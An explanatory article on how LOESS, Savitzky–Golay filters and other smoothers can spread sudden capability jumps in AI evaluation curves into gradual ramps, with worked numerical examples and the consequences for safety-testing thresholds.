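# Can LOESS and similar smoothing hide sudden capability jumps in AI evaluation curves?

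## What does it mean for an AI evaluation curve to jump, and why would anyone smooth it?

An AI evaluation curve plots model scores on a test against training time, model size or release date. Because the scores are noisy and measurements are few, analysts often smooth the points or draw a trend through them. Two standard smoothing methods are local regression (LOESS) and the Savitzky–Golay filter, which replace each score with an estimate based on that score and the ones near it. This reduces noise, but it also spreads a sudden change over the neighbouring points, so an abrupt gain in ability may look gradual.

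### Scores, checkpoints and axes

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns about 25%, so the curve for such a test starts near 25% rather than zero.

The horizontal axis may be the training step. Each step is one small update to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can test them later. Saving one at every step would take too much computing time and storage. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), a study of how a language model learns grammar, kept checkpoints at steps 100, 350 and 1,250 and then at increasingly wide intervals up to step 30,800, because behaviour changes fastest early in training.

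A second kind of axis shows either model size, counted in parameters, or training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. Each point on such a curve is a separate model, so filling a gap requires another training run.

The third axis is release date, which mixes models from different developers, built in different ways and on different budgets. If a company trains a model with a hundred times the compute of its last one and releases it a month later, the score may jump when plotted by date even if it follows the usual trend when plotted by compute. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes fairly smooth progress relative to compute, data and research effort, but makes no such assumption about calendar time.

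### Emergent abilities and safety testing

Much of the interest in sudden gains goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They wrote that such an ability therefore couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a plot, performance stays near chance until the models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance.

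Three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is a standard example of a jump. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, report that every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Over the same range of sizes, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text in general, fell smoothly and predictably. Ganguli and colleagues compare a specific ability like addition to a single day's weather, and the loss to a seasonal average, which is easier to forecast. They also note that sudden gains occur while a single model is being trained, which researchers call "grokking".

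Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) named the two parts of emergence sharpness and unpredictability in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which traces most reported cases to the choice of metric. An ability can have one without the other. One that rose steadily after a long flat stretch would satisfy Wei and colleagues' one-sentence definition, which does not strictly require sharpness. Even so, the majority of the roughly 100 papers in a recent review equate emergence with a discontinuous appearance of abilities, according to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025).

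Sudden jumps matter for safety because developers test for dangerous abilities at intervals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit evaluator, lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the items that companies' policies specify. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. The margin between the alert threshold and the critical level is the "safety buffer". If, for illustration, the alert threshold is a score of 40 and the danger level is 50, a model that starts at 24 and gains 5 points between assessments triggers the alert at 44, and is assessed once more before it crosses 50. A model that jumps from 24 to 55 between two assessments is already past the danger level when it triggers the alert.

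According to the DeepMind plan, less predictable improvements require wider safety margins, and at some point adequate margins become impractical. The plan allows for sudden gains that are not too large, too frequent or too general. Its literature survey found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90% on a task, and the two it describes each involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute.

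### Jump, steep rise and break

A *jump* is a change in the true score that takes no longer than the gap between two neighbouring measurements. A *steep rise* is a fast but continuous change that more closely spaced measurements would show as a slope. A *break* is a lasting change in the slope of a trend. Scores of 20, 22, 24, 30 and 36 contain a break but no jump, because the gain per measurement rises from 2 points to 6 and stays there.

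Whether a change counts as a jump depends on how far apart the measurements are. Imagine a developer who tests a model every 1,000 steps and gets scores of 25, 26, 24, 55 and 56. The table shows two of the many histories that fit those scores, with results the developer might get by going back and testing three more checkpoints. The scores are invented, with noise of at most about a point.

| Training step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,250 | 3,500 | 3,750 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
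|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 25 | 26 | 24 | – | – | – | 55 | 56 |
| Run A, more tests | 25 | 26 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Run B, more tests | 25 | 26 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 54 | 55 | 56 |

Tested every 1,000 steps, both runs show a jump. Tested every 250 steps, run A shows a steep rise of about 8 points per test, while run B still jumps, now between steps 3,500 and 3,750. Testing run B every 10 steps might turn that jump into a slope too.

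On the step axis, this refinement can continue down to a single update if the developer saved enough checkpoints. On the size axis, cost limits it much sooner. GPT-3's score rises from 8% to 80% across a thirteenfold difference in parameters, with no model of the family in between, so the two scores fit a sudden threshold and a steady climb equally well. The DeepMind plan makes the same point about the field as a whole, noting that a smooth process can look discontinuous when five data points are spread over many orders of magnitude of scale.

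How much this relativity matters depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know how a network learns addition needs the finer measurements. An evaluator who tests once every 1,000 steps gets no warning in run A or run B, so both are equally bad for that evaluator.

### Noise and the case for smoothing

Noise is variation in a score that does not reflect a lasting change in ability. Some of it comes from the questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The true score is the average over the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and that average. For answers marked simply right or wrong,

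SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the share of correct answers and N the number of questions. With 200 questions and a score of 50%, this gives √(0.25/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors to either side, then runs from about 43% to 57%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. Some well-known tests are small: HumanEval, a test of programming, has 164 questions, and at scores in the mid-80s its standard error is about 3 points.

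If the invented scores above came from a 200-question test, the differences between 25, 26 and 24 could easily be noise, since the standard error at that level is 3.1 points. The gain from 24 to 55 is almost seven times the standard error of the difference, which would be 4.6 points even if the two tests used different questions. Noise of this size can hide a small jump or look like one, but it can't account for or hide a jump of 31 points.

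The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but MGSM repeats each of 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, for 2,500 questions in all. When Miller accounted for this repetition, the standard error nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Scores also vary by chance because a language model picks its words partly at random and can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, this randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance and the choice of questions for one third. Every checkpoint usually faces the same questions, so a set that happens to be hard lowers all the scores together and leaves the curve's shape much the same, but random answering affects each checkpoint separately and makes the curve jagged.

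The formula leaves out another source of noise, the model's own fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models that first trained on artificial data with models that did not. In one comparison at 500 million parameters, the artificial data seemed to add 2.93 points on a grammar test at step 10,000. Averaged over six checkpoints from step 5,000 on, the difference was −0.28 points, and only two of the six favoured the artificial data. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the open language model of that name, measured this kind of noise over the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and dropped some benchmarks. It found that on certain yes-or-no tests, models tend to swing between giving mostly the more common answer and mostly the rarer one.

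Smoothing is a reasonable response to scores like these. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averaged the scores of neighbouring checkpoints to predict which of two models would turn out better. This improved predictions by 2.4% across 30 tasks, with gains on all but two. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) tested most of its models every 250 steps and, following that result, applied a moving average over windows of 20 checkpoints, or about 5,000 steps. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) smoothed its training curves for other reasons, partly to tell similar curves apart by eye and partly to estimate a critical moment in training reliably.

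Smoothing uses neighbouring scores to estimate the true score at a given point. This works only if the true score is nearly the same at both points or changes between them in a way the method can follow, which is not the case at a jump.

### Four things called "smooth"

Writers on AI progress use "smooth" for at least four different operations. Each can hide a jump in a different way, so we need to examine each one separately.

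LOESS and the Savitzky–Golay filter smooth along the horizontal axis. The simplest version of this is a moving average. If each of the middle three scores in 25, 26, 24, 55, 56 is replaced with the mean of itself and its two neighbours, the series becomes 25, 25, 35, 45, 56. The largest gain between neighbours shrinks from 31 points to 11, so anyone who sized a safety buffer from the smoothed values would make it far too narrow. Some researchers apply the same idea to the models themselves. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) includes experiments that merge the parameters of 2 to 20 adjacent checkpoints into one model and test it. LOESS itself is harder to find on evaluation curves. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of how readily models follow hints, uses its straight-line form under the older name LOWESS, but the horizontal axis there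 is how often a model gives an answer without the hint, not training or model size.

**Switching to a continuous metric** changes what the vertical axis measures. An ordinary score counts each answer as simply right or wrong, while a continuous metric gives partial credit, for instance based on the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The new curve can change gradually where the old one jumps, and both can be correct. Each point is calculated without using neighbouring points. However, the new curve may hide a sudden change in something users care about, such as whether a whole program runs.

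**Averaging over questions or training runs** combines many curves into one. Suppose ten runs of the same model each jump from 25 to 55, but each at a different one of ten successive checkpoints. Their mean climbs in a straight line, 3 points per checkpoint, although no single run improves gradually. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect within the loss, where a smooth total is made up of many short, steep drops on individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model predicts. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models that differed only in their seed, the number that determines the random starting parameters and the order of the data. Some seeds produced gradual curves and others produced sudden ones.

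**Fitting a smooth formula** means choosing a family of curves in advance and finding the one that best matches the data. Most such families, including the power laws that describe loss well, contain no jumps, so a jump in the data can only show up as a poor fit around one point. An S-shaped curve can be made as steep as the data require. But when the whole rise falls between two measurements, a very steep S and an almost vertical one fit equally well, so the fitted steepness means little.

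The operations also differ in how easily a reader can undo them. If the raw scores are plotted behind a smoothed line or a fitted formula, the reader can see how it changed a jump. The reader needs the separate results for each question or run to undo an average, and the model's original answers to undo a change of metric. Developers publish those answers much less often than scores.

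## How do LOESS and the Savitzky–Golay filter work?

LOESS and the Savitzky–Golay filter both fit a short line or curve to a few neighbouring scores, keep the fitted value at the centre, and move on to the next point. LOESS gives nearer scores more weight and can handle uneven spacing, while the Savitzky–Golay filter weights every score in the window equally and needs even spacing. Even spacing reduces the filter's calculation to multiplying the scores in each window by the same set of numbers.

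In an invented training run, a developer tests ten checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, and gets scores of 25, 26, 31, 39, 37, 44, 43, 45, 50 and 47. The true score is 39 + 3x − x²/4, where x is the number of checkpoints after step 5,000 (negative for earlier ones), so it rises a little more slowly each time. The rest of each measured score is noise, and there is no jump.

### LOESS step by step

*Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots* (Cleveland, 1979) describes the method for data with one horizontal-axis variable. The score at step 5,000 is smoothed as follows.

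1. Choose the span, the fraction of all points to use in each fit. A span of 0.7 takes the seven nearest of the ten checkpoints, counting the one at step 5,000 itself. The half-width h is the distance to the farthest of the seven, here 3,000 steps.
2. Give each point the tricube weight w = (1 − |u|³)³, where u is its distance from the centre divided by h. Any point with |u| of 1 or more gets zero. The weights are 1 at the centre, 0.89 one checkpoint away, 0.35 two away and 0 three away. Only five of the seven scores therefore count.
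3. Fit a straight line by weighted least squares. That means finding the a and b that minimise

   Σ wₖ (yₖ − a − b(xₖ − x₀))²

   where yₖ is the score at position xₖ and x₀ is the centre. To fit a parabola instead, subtract a further term c(xₖ − x₀)² inside the bracket.
4. Keep a, the height of the line at the centre, and discard the rest of the line.
5. Move to the next checkpoint and start again with new weights.

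The window is symmetrical around step 5,000, so the line's slope doesn't affect its height there, and a is a weighted mean of the scores. Dividing the weights by their sum gives 0.287 for the centre, 0.256 for each neighbour and 0.100 for each of the two points beyond them. The smoothed score is 0.287 × 37 + 0.256 × (39 + 44) + 0.100 × (31 + 43) = 39.3, close to the true 39.

At the ends of the curve, the window is lopsided. The seven checkpoints nearest to step 10,000 all lie at or before it, and h grows to 6,000 steps. The last score supplies 63% of its own smoothed value, compared with 29% for a score in the middle of the curve. The newest checkpoint, often the one a developer cares about most, is therefore smoothed the least.

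Cleveland thought a straight line was adequate for almost all purposes. Cleveland and Devlin (1988), in *Locally Weighted Regression*, extended the method to several variables and used the name "loess". They found that parabolas tend to do better where the true surface has peaks and troughs. In their map of a spiral galaxy, the measured velocities ran from 1,409 to 1,785 kilometres per second. Parabolas with a span of 0.4 kept most of that range, from 1,440 to 1,757. Straight lines could follow the curvature only at a span of about 0.1, and the result was very noisy.

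The scale of the horizontal axis can also change the LOESS curve, even with identical scores and settings, because the weights depend on distance along that axis. Suppose an analyst has models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters, and smooths the score of the 4-billion model with a span of 1. On a linear axis, the farthest model is 12 billion parameters away, so the 1-billion model gets a weight of 0.95. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling is one step, the 1-billion model is at the edge of the window and gets a weight of zero.

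All of this rests on an assumption that Cleveland states openly: each measurement is the value of a smooth function plus random error.

### Discounting outliers

A single bad score can pull the fitted line towards it. In Cleveland's data on the wear of 30 rubber specimens, one outlier substantially distorted the smoothed curve. His 1979 version of the method therefore adds rounds of correction for outliers.

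After the first pass, the analyst computes each point's residual e, the measured score minus the smoothed one, and finds s, the median of the residuals' absolute sizes. Each point then gets a second weight,

δ = (1 − (e/6s)²)² if |e| < 6s, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst repeats every local fit, weighting each score by the product of the two weights, δ × w. If the median residual is 1 point, a score 3 points off the curve keeps 56% of its weight, and a score 6 or more points off gets zero weight. Cleveland's trials on many real and artificial data sets suggested that two rounds are enough for almost all situations.

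The median s comes from the whole curve, not from the window around each point. Quantargo's *Robust Local Regression*, a help page for an equivalent R function, also describes an alternative that estimates the scale separately in each neighbourhood. If some parts of an evaluation curve are much noisier than others, ordinary scores in the noisy parts can lose weight under a global s merely because the rest of the curve is less noisy.

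For evaluation curves, these rounds are useful when one test run fails, for instance because a formatting error made the marking program reject correct answers. But δ depends only on the size of the residual, so the rounds treat a real change that lasts for one checkpoint the same way as a failed run.

### The Savitzky–Golay filter

Abraham Savitzky and Marcel Golay published their filter in 1964, fifteen years before Cleveland's paper, to clean up readings from chemical instruments such as spectrometers. Cortiella, Park and Doostan (2022), in *A Priori Denoising Strategies for Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, write it and locally weighted regression as a single weighted least-squares formula. The formula gives the standard filter when every weight inside the window is 1 and every weight outside is 0. The paper adds that some fields call the filter LOESS when the spacing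 and window are constant, so a chart labeled LOESS may show a Savitzky–Golay filter.

For a window of five points, number the positions x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and fit the parabola a + bx + cx². Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives two equations that involve a:

Σy = 5a + 10c

Σx²y = 10a + 34c

The slope b drops out because the positions are symmetrical. Eliminating c leaves a = (17Σy − 5Σx²y)/35, so the score at position x has the multiplier (17 − 5x²)/35. The five multipliers are

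(−3, 12, 17, 12, −3)/35.

The Savitzky–Golay weights sum to 1 and stay the same wherever the window sits. The outer weights are negative because the fit allows for curvature. High outer scores suggest that the curve bends upwards away from the centre, which lowers the estimate in the middle.

At step 5,000 the filter gives (−3 × 31 + 12 × 39 + 17 × 37 + 12 × 44 − 3 × 43)/35 = 40.1. The table compares the filter with other smoothers that use the same five scores around each checkpoint.

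| Training step | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 35.8 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 44.0 |
| Measured score | 39 | 37 | 44 | 43 |
| Five-point average | 35.4 | 38.8 | 41.6 | 43.8 |
| Savitzky–Golay, parabola | 36.3 | 40.1 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| LOESS, line | 35.6 | 39.3 | 41.5 | 43.9 |
| LOESS, parabola | 36.5 | 39.8 | 41.8 | 43.9 |

Every method removes the two false dips, from 39 to 37 and from 44 to 43. The plain average does well here because the true curve bends only slightly.

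The fixed multipliers need a full window, so they can't produce values for the first two and last two checkpoints. Software usually fills these in by fitting a parabola to the five points at each end and using its values at the missing checkpoints. A bigger limitation is that the multipliers require evenly spaced checkpoints. They wouldn't work along the step axis in the grammar study, where the gaps between checkpoints keep widening, but LOESS would work there unchanged.

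The Savitzky–Golay filter is attractive mainly because it keeps the shape of peaks better than a moving average does, but many statisticians don't consider it rigorous. *Confidence Intervals for the Savitzky-Golay Filter* (2024) quotes a textbook's statement that smoothing "lies in a murky area", and proposes a way to calculate confidence intervals for the filter's output.

### How much noise smoothing removes

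Suppose the noise at each checkpoint is independent and has the same standard deviation σ. Oxby (2021), in *An Optimal Weighting Function for the Savitzky-Golay Filter*, shows that the variance of the smoothed noise is then σ² times the sum of the squared multipliers. The standard deviation therefore shrinks by the factor

√(c₁² + c₂² + … + c_q²)

for a window of q points. An average of five points has multipliers of 0.2, so its factor is √0.2 = 0.45. For the five Savitzky–Golay multipliers the factor is √(17/35) = 0.70. Noise of 3 points falls to 1.3 with the average and to 2.1 with the filter. In the LOESS example, the factor is 0.48 for a line and 0.70 for a parabola. At the final checkpoint the line's factor rises to 0.77.

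These figures apply only to noise that differs from one checkpoint to the next. Smoothing does not reduce the error that all checkpoints share when they are tested on the same hard questions. Noise that partly carries over from one checkpoint to the next falls by less than the formula predicts.

How well each method removes noise also depends on the noise's pattern. If the scores alternate between 1 point too high and 1 point too low, the five-point Savitzky–Golay filter leaves errors of 0.37 points, with the highs and lows swapped. A five-point average leaves 0.20, and LOESS with a line leaves less than 0.03. In *Why and How Savitzky−Golay Filters Should Be Replaced*, Schmid, Rath and Diebold (2022) say the filter generally suppresses rapid fluctuations poorly. They trace this to the abrupt edge of the window, where a score goes from counting in full to not counting at all. Weights that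 taper off towards the edge, like those in LOESS, largely fix this, although the window must be about 30 to 70% larger to cover the same range of frequencies.

Tapering makes the curve look smoother but each point on it slightly less accurate. For a five-point average, Oxby's formulas show that the best tapered weights leave about 6% more noise variance than equal weights, but reduce the variance of the differences between successive smoothed noise values by 29%. A reader therefore can't judge how close a curve is to the true scores by how smooth it looks.

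### Bias and variance as the window grows

A wider window averages out more noise, but it also brings in scores from places where the true score was different. The first effect reduces the variance of the estimate, and the second can increase its bias, the error that would remain even if the measurements contained no noise. The two combine as

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

In the invented run, the average over a window of 2m + 1 data points is too low by m(m + 1)/12, because the true curve bends downwards. With noise of 3 points, the errors in the middle of a long series would be as follows, where the total is the root mean squared error.

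| Points in window | Bias of average | Noise left by average | Total error, average | Total error, parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | – |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The average is most accurate with five points. The Savitzky–Golay parabola has no bias here because the invented curve is a parabola, so its error keeps falling as the window widens. On a real curve, its error would eventually rise too, as the average's does. Cortiella and colleagues note that raising the polynomial's degree, like narrowing the window, reduces bias and increases variance, but that the degree usually affects the result less than the window's width does.

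Cleveland advised making the span as large as possible without distorting the pattern in the data. For a curve drawn over visible data points, he suggested a span between 0.2 and 0.8, starting at 0.5, because readers can partly correct for a poor choice by eye. When readers would see the smoothed values without the points, he wanted more care and recommended cross-validation, which means leaving out each point in turn, predicting it from the others, and picking the span with the smallest total squared error. For measurements of lead in the blood of 158 workers, this gave a span of 0.49. Cleveland and Devlin preferred to plot the estimated error against the flexibility of the fit and let the analyst choose.

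Both procedures select one span for the whole curve. If a run has a long flat stretch and a short steep one, most of the points are in the flat stretch, where a wide window works well. The chosen span may then be much too wide for the steep part.

### The exponential moving average in training dashboards

The smoothed lines that developers watch during training usually come from a simpler method. An exponential moving average updates a running value each time a new measurement yₜ arrives:

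sₜ = βsₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)yₜ

The setting β lies between 0 and 1. TensorBoard, Google's tool for plotting training runs, sets β with a smoothing slider, which defaults to 0.6. At that value, the newest measurement gets a weight of 0.4, the one before it 0.24, the one before that 0.144, and so on. TensorBoard also corrects for the missing history at the start of a run.

Once the run is well under way, the method multiplies independent noise by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is 0.5 for β = 0.6 and 0.23 for β = 0.9. Unlike LOESS and the Savitzky–Golay filter, it uses no later measurements, so plotted points don't change when new ones arrive, but the smoothed line lags behind the scores. On a steady slope the lag is β/(1 − β) measurements, or 1.5 for β = 0.6 and 9 for β = 0.9.

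For the invented run, β = 0.6 gives smoothed scores of 33.3, 34.9, 38.7 and 40.5 at steps 4,000 to 7,000, which are 2.5 to 4.1 points below the true scores. A lag of 1.5 measurements hardly matters for a training loss logged at every step, but it amounts to 1,500 steps for a test given every 1,000 steps. If a developer were waiting for a score to cross a safety threshold, the smoothed line would cross it late.

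### Default settings in common software

Many analysts never choose a span, so the software's default determines how much their published curves are smoothed. Defaults differ even between functions with nearly the same name.

| Function | Span | Local fit | Outlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, `loess` | 0.75 | parabola | none |
| R, `lowess` | 2/3 | line | 3 |
| Python, statsmodels `lowess` | 2/3 | line | 3 |
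| R, ggplot2 `geom_smooth`, under 1,000 points | 0.75 | parabola | none |

For groups of 1,000 points or more, ggplot2 switches to a different smoother, a penalised spline. If the user sets a logarithmic scale, ggplot2 takes logarithms before smoothing. SciPy's `savgol_filter`, the usual Python version of the Savitzky–Golay filter, requires the user to supply the window and polynomial degree.

R's `lowess` also has a setting called delta, which lets it skip the local fit at points very close to the last one and interpolate between fits. In its documentation for a similar function, TIBCO recommends raising delta when the calculation is slow, because the running time grows with the square of the number of points. R's default is 1% of the range of x values. That rarely matters for evenly spaced checkpoints, but on a linear axis of model sizes from 100 million to 100 billion parameters, every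 model below about 1 billion lies within that distance of the smallest.

The default spans are wide, and testing more checkpoints does not narrow them. With ten evenly spaced checkpoints, each default in the table gives weight to five scores around a middle checkpoint. If the developer tests 100 checkpoints over the same 10,000 steps, a span of 0.75 covers 75 of them, and h rises from 3,000 to 3,700 steps. The extra tests reduce the noise, but the smoothed curve shows no finer detail in time unless the analyst lowers the span.

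## What does smoothing do to a sudden jump?

Smoothing turns a sudden jump into a ramp whose length depends on the smoothing window, not on how quickly the model improved. At common default settings, an instant gain in the middle of a run spreads over a fifth to a third of the horizontal axis. Fitting parabolas instead of straight lines shortens the ramp but adds overshoot, a false dip before the jump and a false hump after it. If the jump comes at the newest checkpoint, the rounds in which LOWESS reduces the weight of outliers can remove it from the curve entirely.

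### The error near a jump

Whenever the window straddles a jump, the local fit mixes scores from before and after it. Gijbels (2008), in *Smoothing and preservation of irregularities using local linear fitting*, gives the resulting error for a straight-line fit to many evenly spaced points, away from the ends of the curve. If the true score jumps by d, then

error = d × (share of the total weight that lies across the jump).

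The smoothed score is too high before an upward jump and too low after it. At the jump, half the weight lies on each side, so the error is d/2, where d is the size of the jump. With LOESS's tricube weights and a window of half-width h, the share of weight on the far side of the jump falls to 29% at a distance of h/4, 11% at h/2, 1% at 3h/4, and zero at h and beyond.

Suppose a developer tests 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the true score jumps from 25 to 55 halfway through. An analyst smooths the scores using LOESS with local straight-line fits, a span of 2/3 and no rounds of outlier downweighting. Near the jump, each fit then reaches about 33 checkpoints to either side (h). Eight checkpoints before the jump, the smoothed score is already about 34.

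Testing more checkpoints at the same span reduces the noise but not the false gain. If each score has independent noise of 3 points, the noise left in the middle of the smoothed curve is about 1.4 points with 10 checkpoints, 0.4 with 100 and 0.14 with 1,000. The false gain at the same place on the axis stays at about 9 points in all three cases.

Gijbels, Lambert and Qiu (2007) state this formally in *Jump-preserving regression and smoothing using local linear fitting*. Near a jump, the ordinary two-sided fit does not approach the true score, however much data there is. If the window narrows as the data accumulate, the affected zone shrinks towards zero, and so does the error averaged over the whole curve. A smoothed curve can therefore have a small average error and still be badly wrong next to the jump. In another paper, Qiu lists running averages and Cleveland's method among the smoothers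 that have this problem.

The shaded band that software often draws around a LOESS curve does not show the error. Cleveland and Devlin derive their confidence intervals by assuming that the fit has no bias, but near a jump, most of the error is bias. In the 100-checkpoint example, a 95% band would extend only about 2 points to either side of the curve, even with the larger residuals that the jump causes. But eight checkpoints before the jump, the curve is about 9 points too high.

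### How long the false ramp is

A common measure of a ramp's length is the 10–90% rise, the distance over which the smoothed curve climbs from 10% to 90% of the jump. As the window slides across the jump, the smoothed score rises in proportion to the share of the weight that is past the jump. With a straight-line fit and tricube weights, that share reaches 10% about 0.51h before the jump and 90% about 0.51h after it, so the rise takes about 1.02h, or half the full window.

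The table shows the same calculation for four smoothers, assuming many evenly spaced points in the window. Overshoot is a percentage of the jump, and the false dip and false hump are the same size.

| Smoother | 10–90% rise | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 1.60h | none |
| LOESS, line | 1.02h | none |
| Savitzky–Golay, parabola | 0.78h | 8% |
| LOESS, parabola | 0.56h | 6% |

If the jump is in the middle of the axis, a span of 2/3 makes h a third of the axis. A LOESS curve fitted with local straight lines then takes 34% of the axis to complete the rise, or 34 of the 100 checkpoints in the example. With local parabolas and a span of 0.75, the rise takes 21%.

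The window also determines how steep the ramp looks, so the ramp's slope doesn't measure how fast the model learned. In *On Jump Structure Consideration in One-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression*, Qiu calculates the slope of an unweighted straight line fitted to a window centred on a jump. Apart from any trend on either side, the slope is 1.5 times the size of the jump divided by the width of the window. For a 30-point jump, a window of 6,000 training steps gives a slope of 7.5 points per 1,000 steps, and a window of 3,000 steps gives 15.

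Smoothing can merge two jumps that are close together into one steady climb. Suppose the score jumps from 25 to 40, stays there for a stretch of 1.2h, and then jumps to 55. Across that flat stretch, a straight-line LOESS curve rises at a nearly constant rate, which varies by less than 7%.

### A jump through a five-point window

Smoothed scores are easy to calculate by hand when there are few checkpoints. The next table shows a jump from 25 to 65 in the middle of a long run without noise. Each smoothed score is calculated from five scores, and for LOESS h is three checkpoints.

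| Position relative to jump | 3 before | 2 before | 1 before | 1 after | 2 after | 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 25 | 25 | 25 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Moving average | 25 | 33 | 41 | 49 | 57 | 65 |
| LOESS, line | 25 | 29.0 | 39.3 | 50.7 | 61.0 | 65 |
| Savitzky–Golay, parabola | 25 | 21.6 | 35.3 | 54.7 | 68.4 | 65 |
| LOESS, parabola | 25 | 21.9 | 34.3 | 55.7 | 68.1 | 65 |

The Savitzky–Golay figures follow from the multipliers (−3, 12, 17, 12, −3)/35. Two checkpoints before the jump, only the last score in the window is a 65, and its multiplier is −3/35. The smoothed score is therefore 25 − 40 × 3/35 = 21.6. One checkpoint before the jump, the window contains two 65s with multipliers of 12/35 and −3/35, so the smoothed score is 25 + 40 × 9/35 = 35.3. The values after the jump mirror those before it.

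Negative multipliers cause the overshoot. Fitting a straight line in a symmetrical window produces no negative multipliers, so it can't overshoot. Widening the Savitzky–Golay window reduces the overshoot only slightly, from 8.6% of the jump with five points to 8.1% with very many, and makes the dip and the hump longer. The dip and the hump can look like real changes in ability, so they could be mistaken for thresholds.

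In every row, the largest gain between neighbouring checkpoints after smoothing equals the original jump times the multiplier applied to the central score. The filter's central multiplier is 17/35, so it reduces the 40-point jump to a gain of 19.4 points. The average's multiplier is 1/5, which leaves 8 points, and LOESS with a line leaves 11.5.

For the moving average and the Savitzky–Golay filter, the central multiplier equals the fraction of the noise variance that remains after smoothing. A moving average that removes four fifths of the noise variance therefore also removes four fifths of the largest gain.

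When the span is wide, the figures for symmetrical windows don't apply to the whole curve. With a span of 0.75, windows are lopsided everywhere except in the middle quarter of the axis. If scores jump from 25 to 55 at the midpoint of many evenly spaced points, smoothing with this span and local parabolas, the defaults in R's `loess`, gives a curve that starts at 29, dips to 22, climbs to 58 and ends at 51. The overshoot is about 9% of the jump, compared with 6% for symmetrical windows, and the final value is 4 points too low even though the model has scored 55 for half the run.

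### Other smoothers have the same problem

Smoothing splines, which ggplot2 uses in a penalised form for large groups of points, fit a curve by balancing closeness to the data against a penalty on bending. *Smoothing splines with some discontinuities* (Pelagatti, Maranzano and Gatto Ronchieri, 2026) explains that a strong penalty spreads a jump over several observations, while a penalty weak enough to let the curve follow the jump also lets it follow the noise everywhere else.

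Their formula for the penalty shows why. For a change Δ over a short interval of length δ, the main term is proportional to Δ²/δ³. Spreading the same change over five intervals instead of one, in a single S-shape, divides that term by 125. The spline fits the points near the jump less closely because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error.

Schmid and colleagues recommend Whittaker–Henderson smoothing, a close relative of splines for evenly spaced data, as one replacement for the Savitzky–Golay filter, but it doesn't preserve jumps either. *Resolving features and derivatives in noisy data using weighted Whittaker-Henderson smoothing* (2025) compares the ordinary version with one in which the analyst specifies where the jumps are. The ordinary version removes the high frequencies that make a jump abrupt and leaves a smooth slope. When the analyst supplies these locations, the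 error stays within the standard deviation of the noise, whatever the size of the jump, but an evaluator looking for an unexpected gain doesn't know where the jumps are.

### A jump at the newest checkpoint

For safety testing, the most important jump is one that has only just happened. Suppose a developer has tested eight evenly spaced checkpoints. The first seven scores are close to 25, and the eighth is 55. An analyst smooths the scores with LOESS, fitting a straight line to the six points nearest each checkpoint.

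At checkpoint 8, the window reaches back to checkpoint 3, so h is five checkpoints. The newest score has a multiplier of 0.697 in the fit at checkpoint 8, 0.390 at checkpoint 7 and 0.100 at checkpoint 6. The smoothed value at checkpoint 8 is therefore 25 + 0.697 × 30 = 45.9. The table compares this result with other methods. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the independent noise that remains at checkpoint 8, as a fraction of the original.

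| Method | Checkpoint 6 | Checkpoint 7 | Checkpoint 8 | Noise left at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 25 | 25 | 55 | 1.00 |
| LOESS, line | 28.0 | 36.7 | 45.9 | 0.81 |
| LOESS, line, outlier rounds | 25 | 25 | 25 | – |
| LOESS, parabola | 22.7 | 31.5 | 52.7 | 0.95 |
| Savitzky–Golay, five points | 22.4 | 32.7 | 51.6 | 0.94 |
| Exponential average, β = 0.6 | 25 | 25 | 37 | 0.50 |

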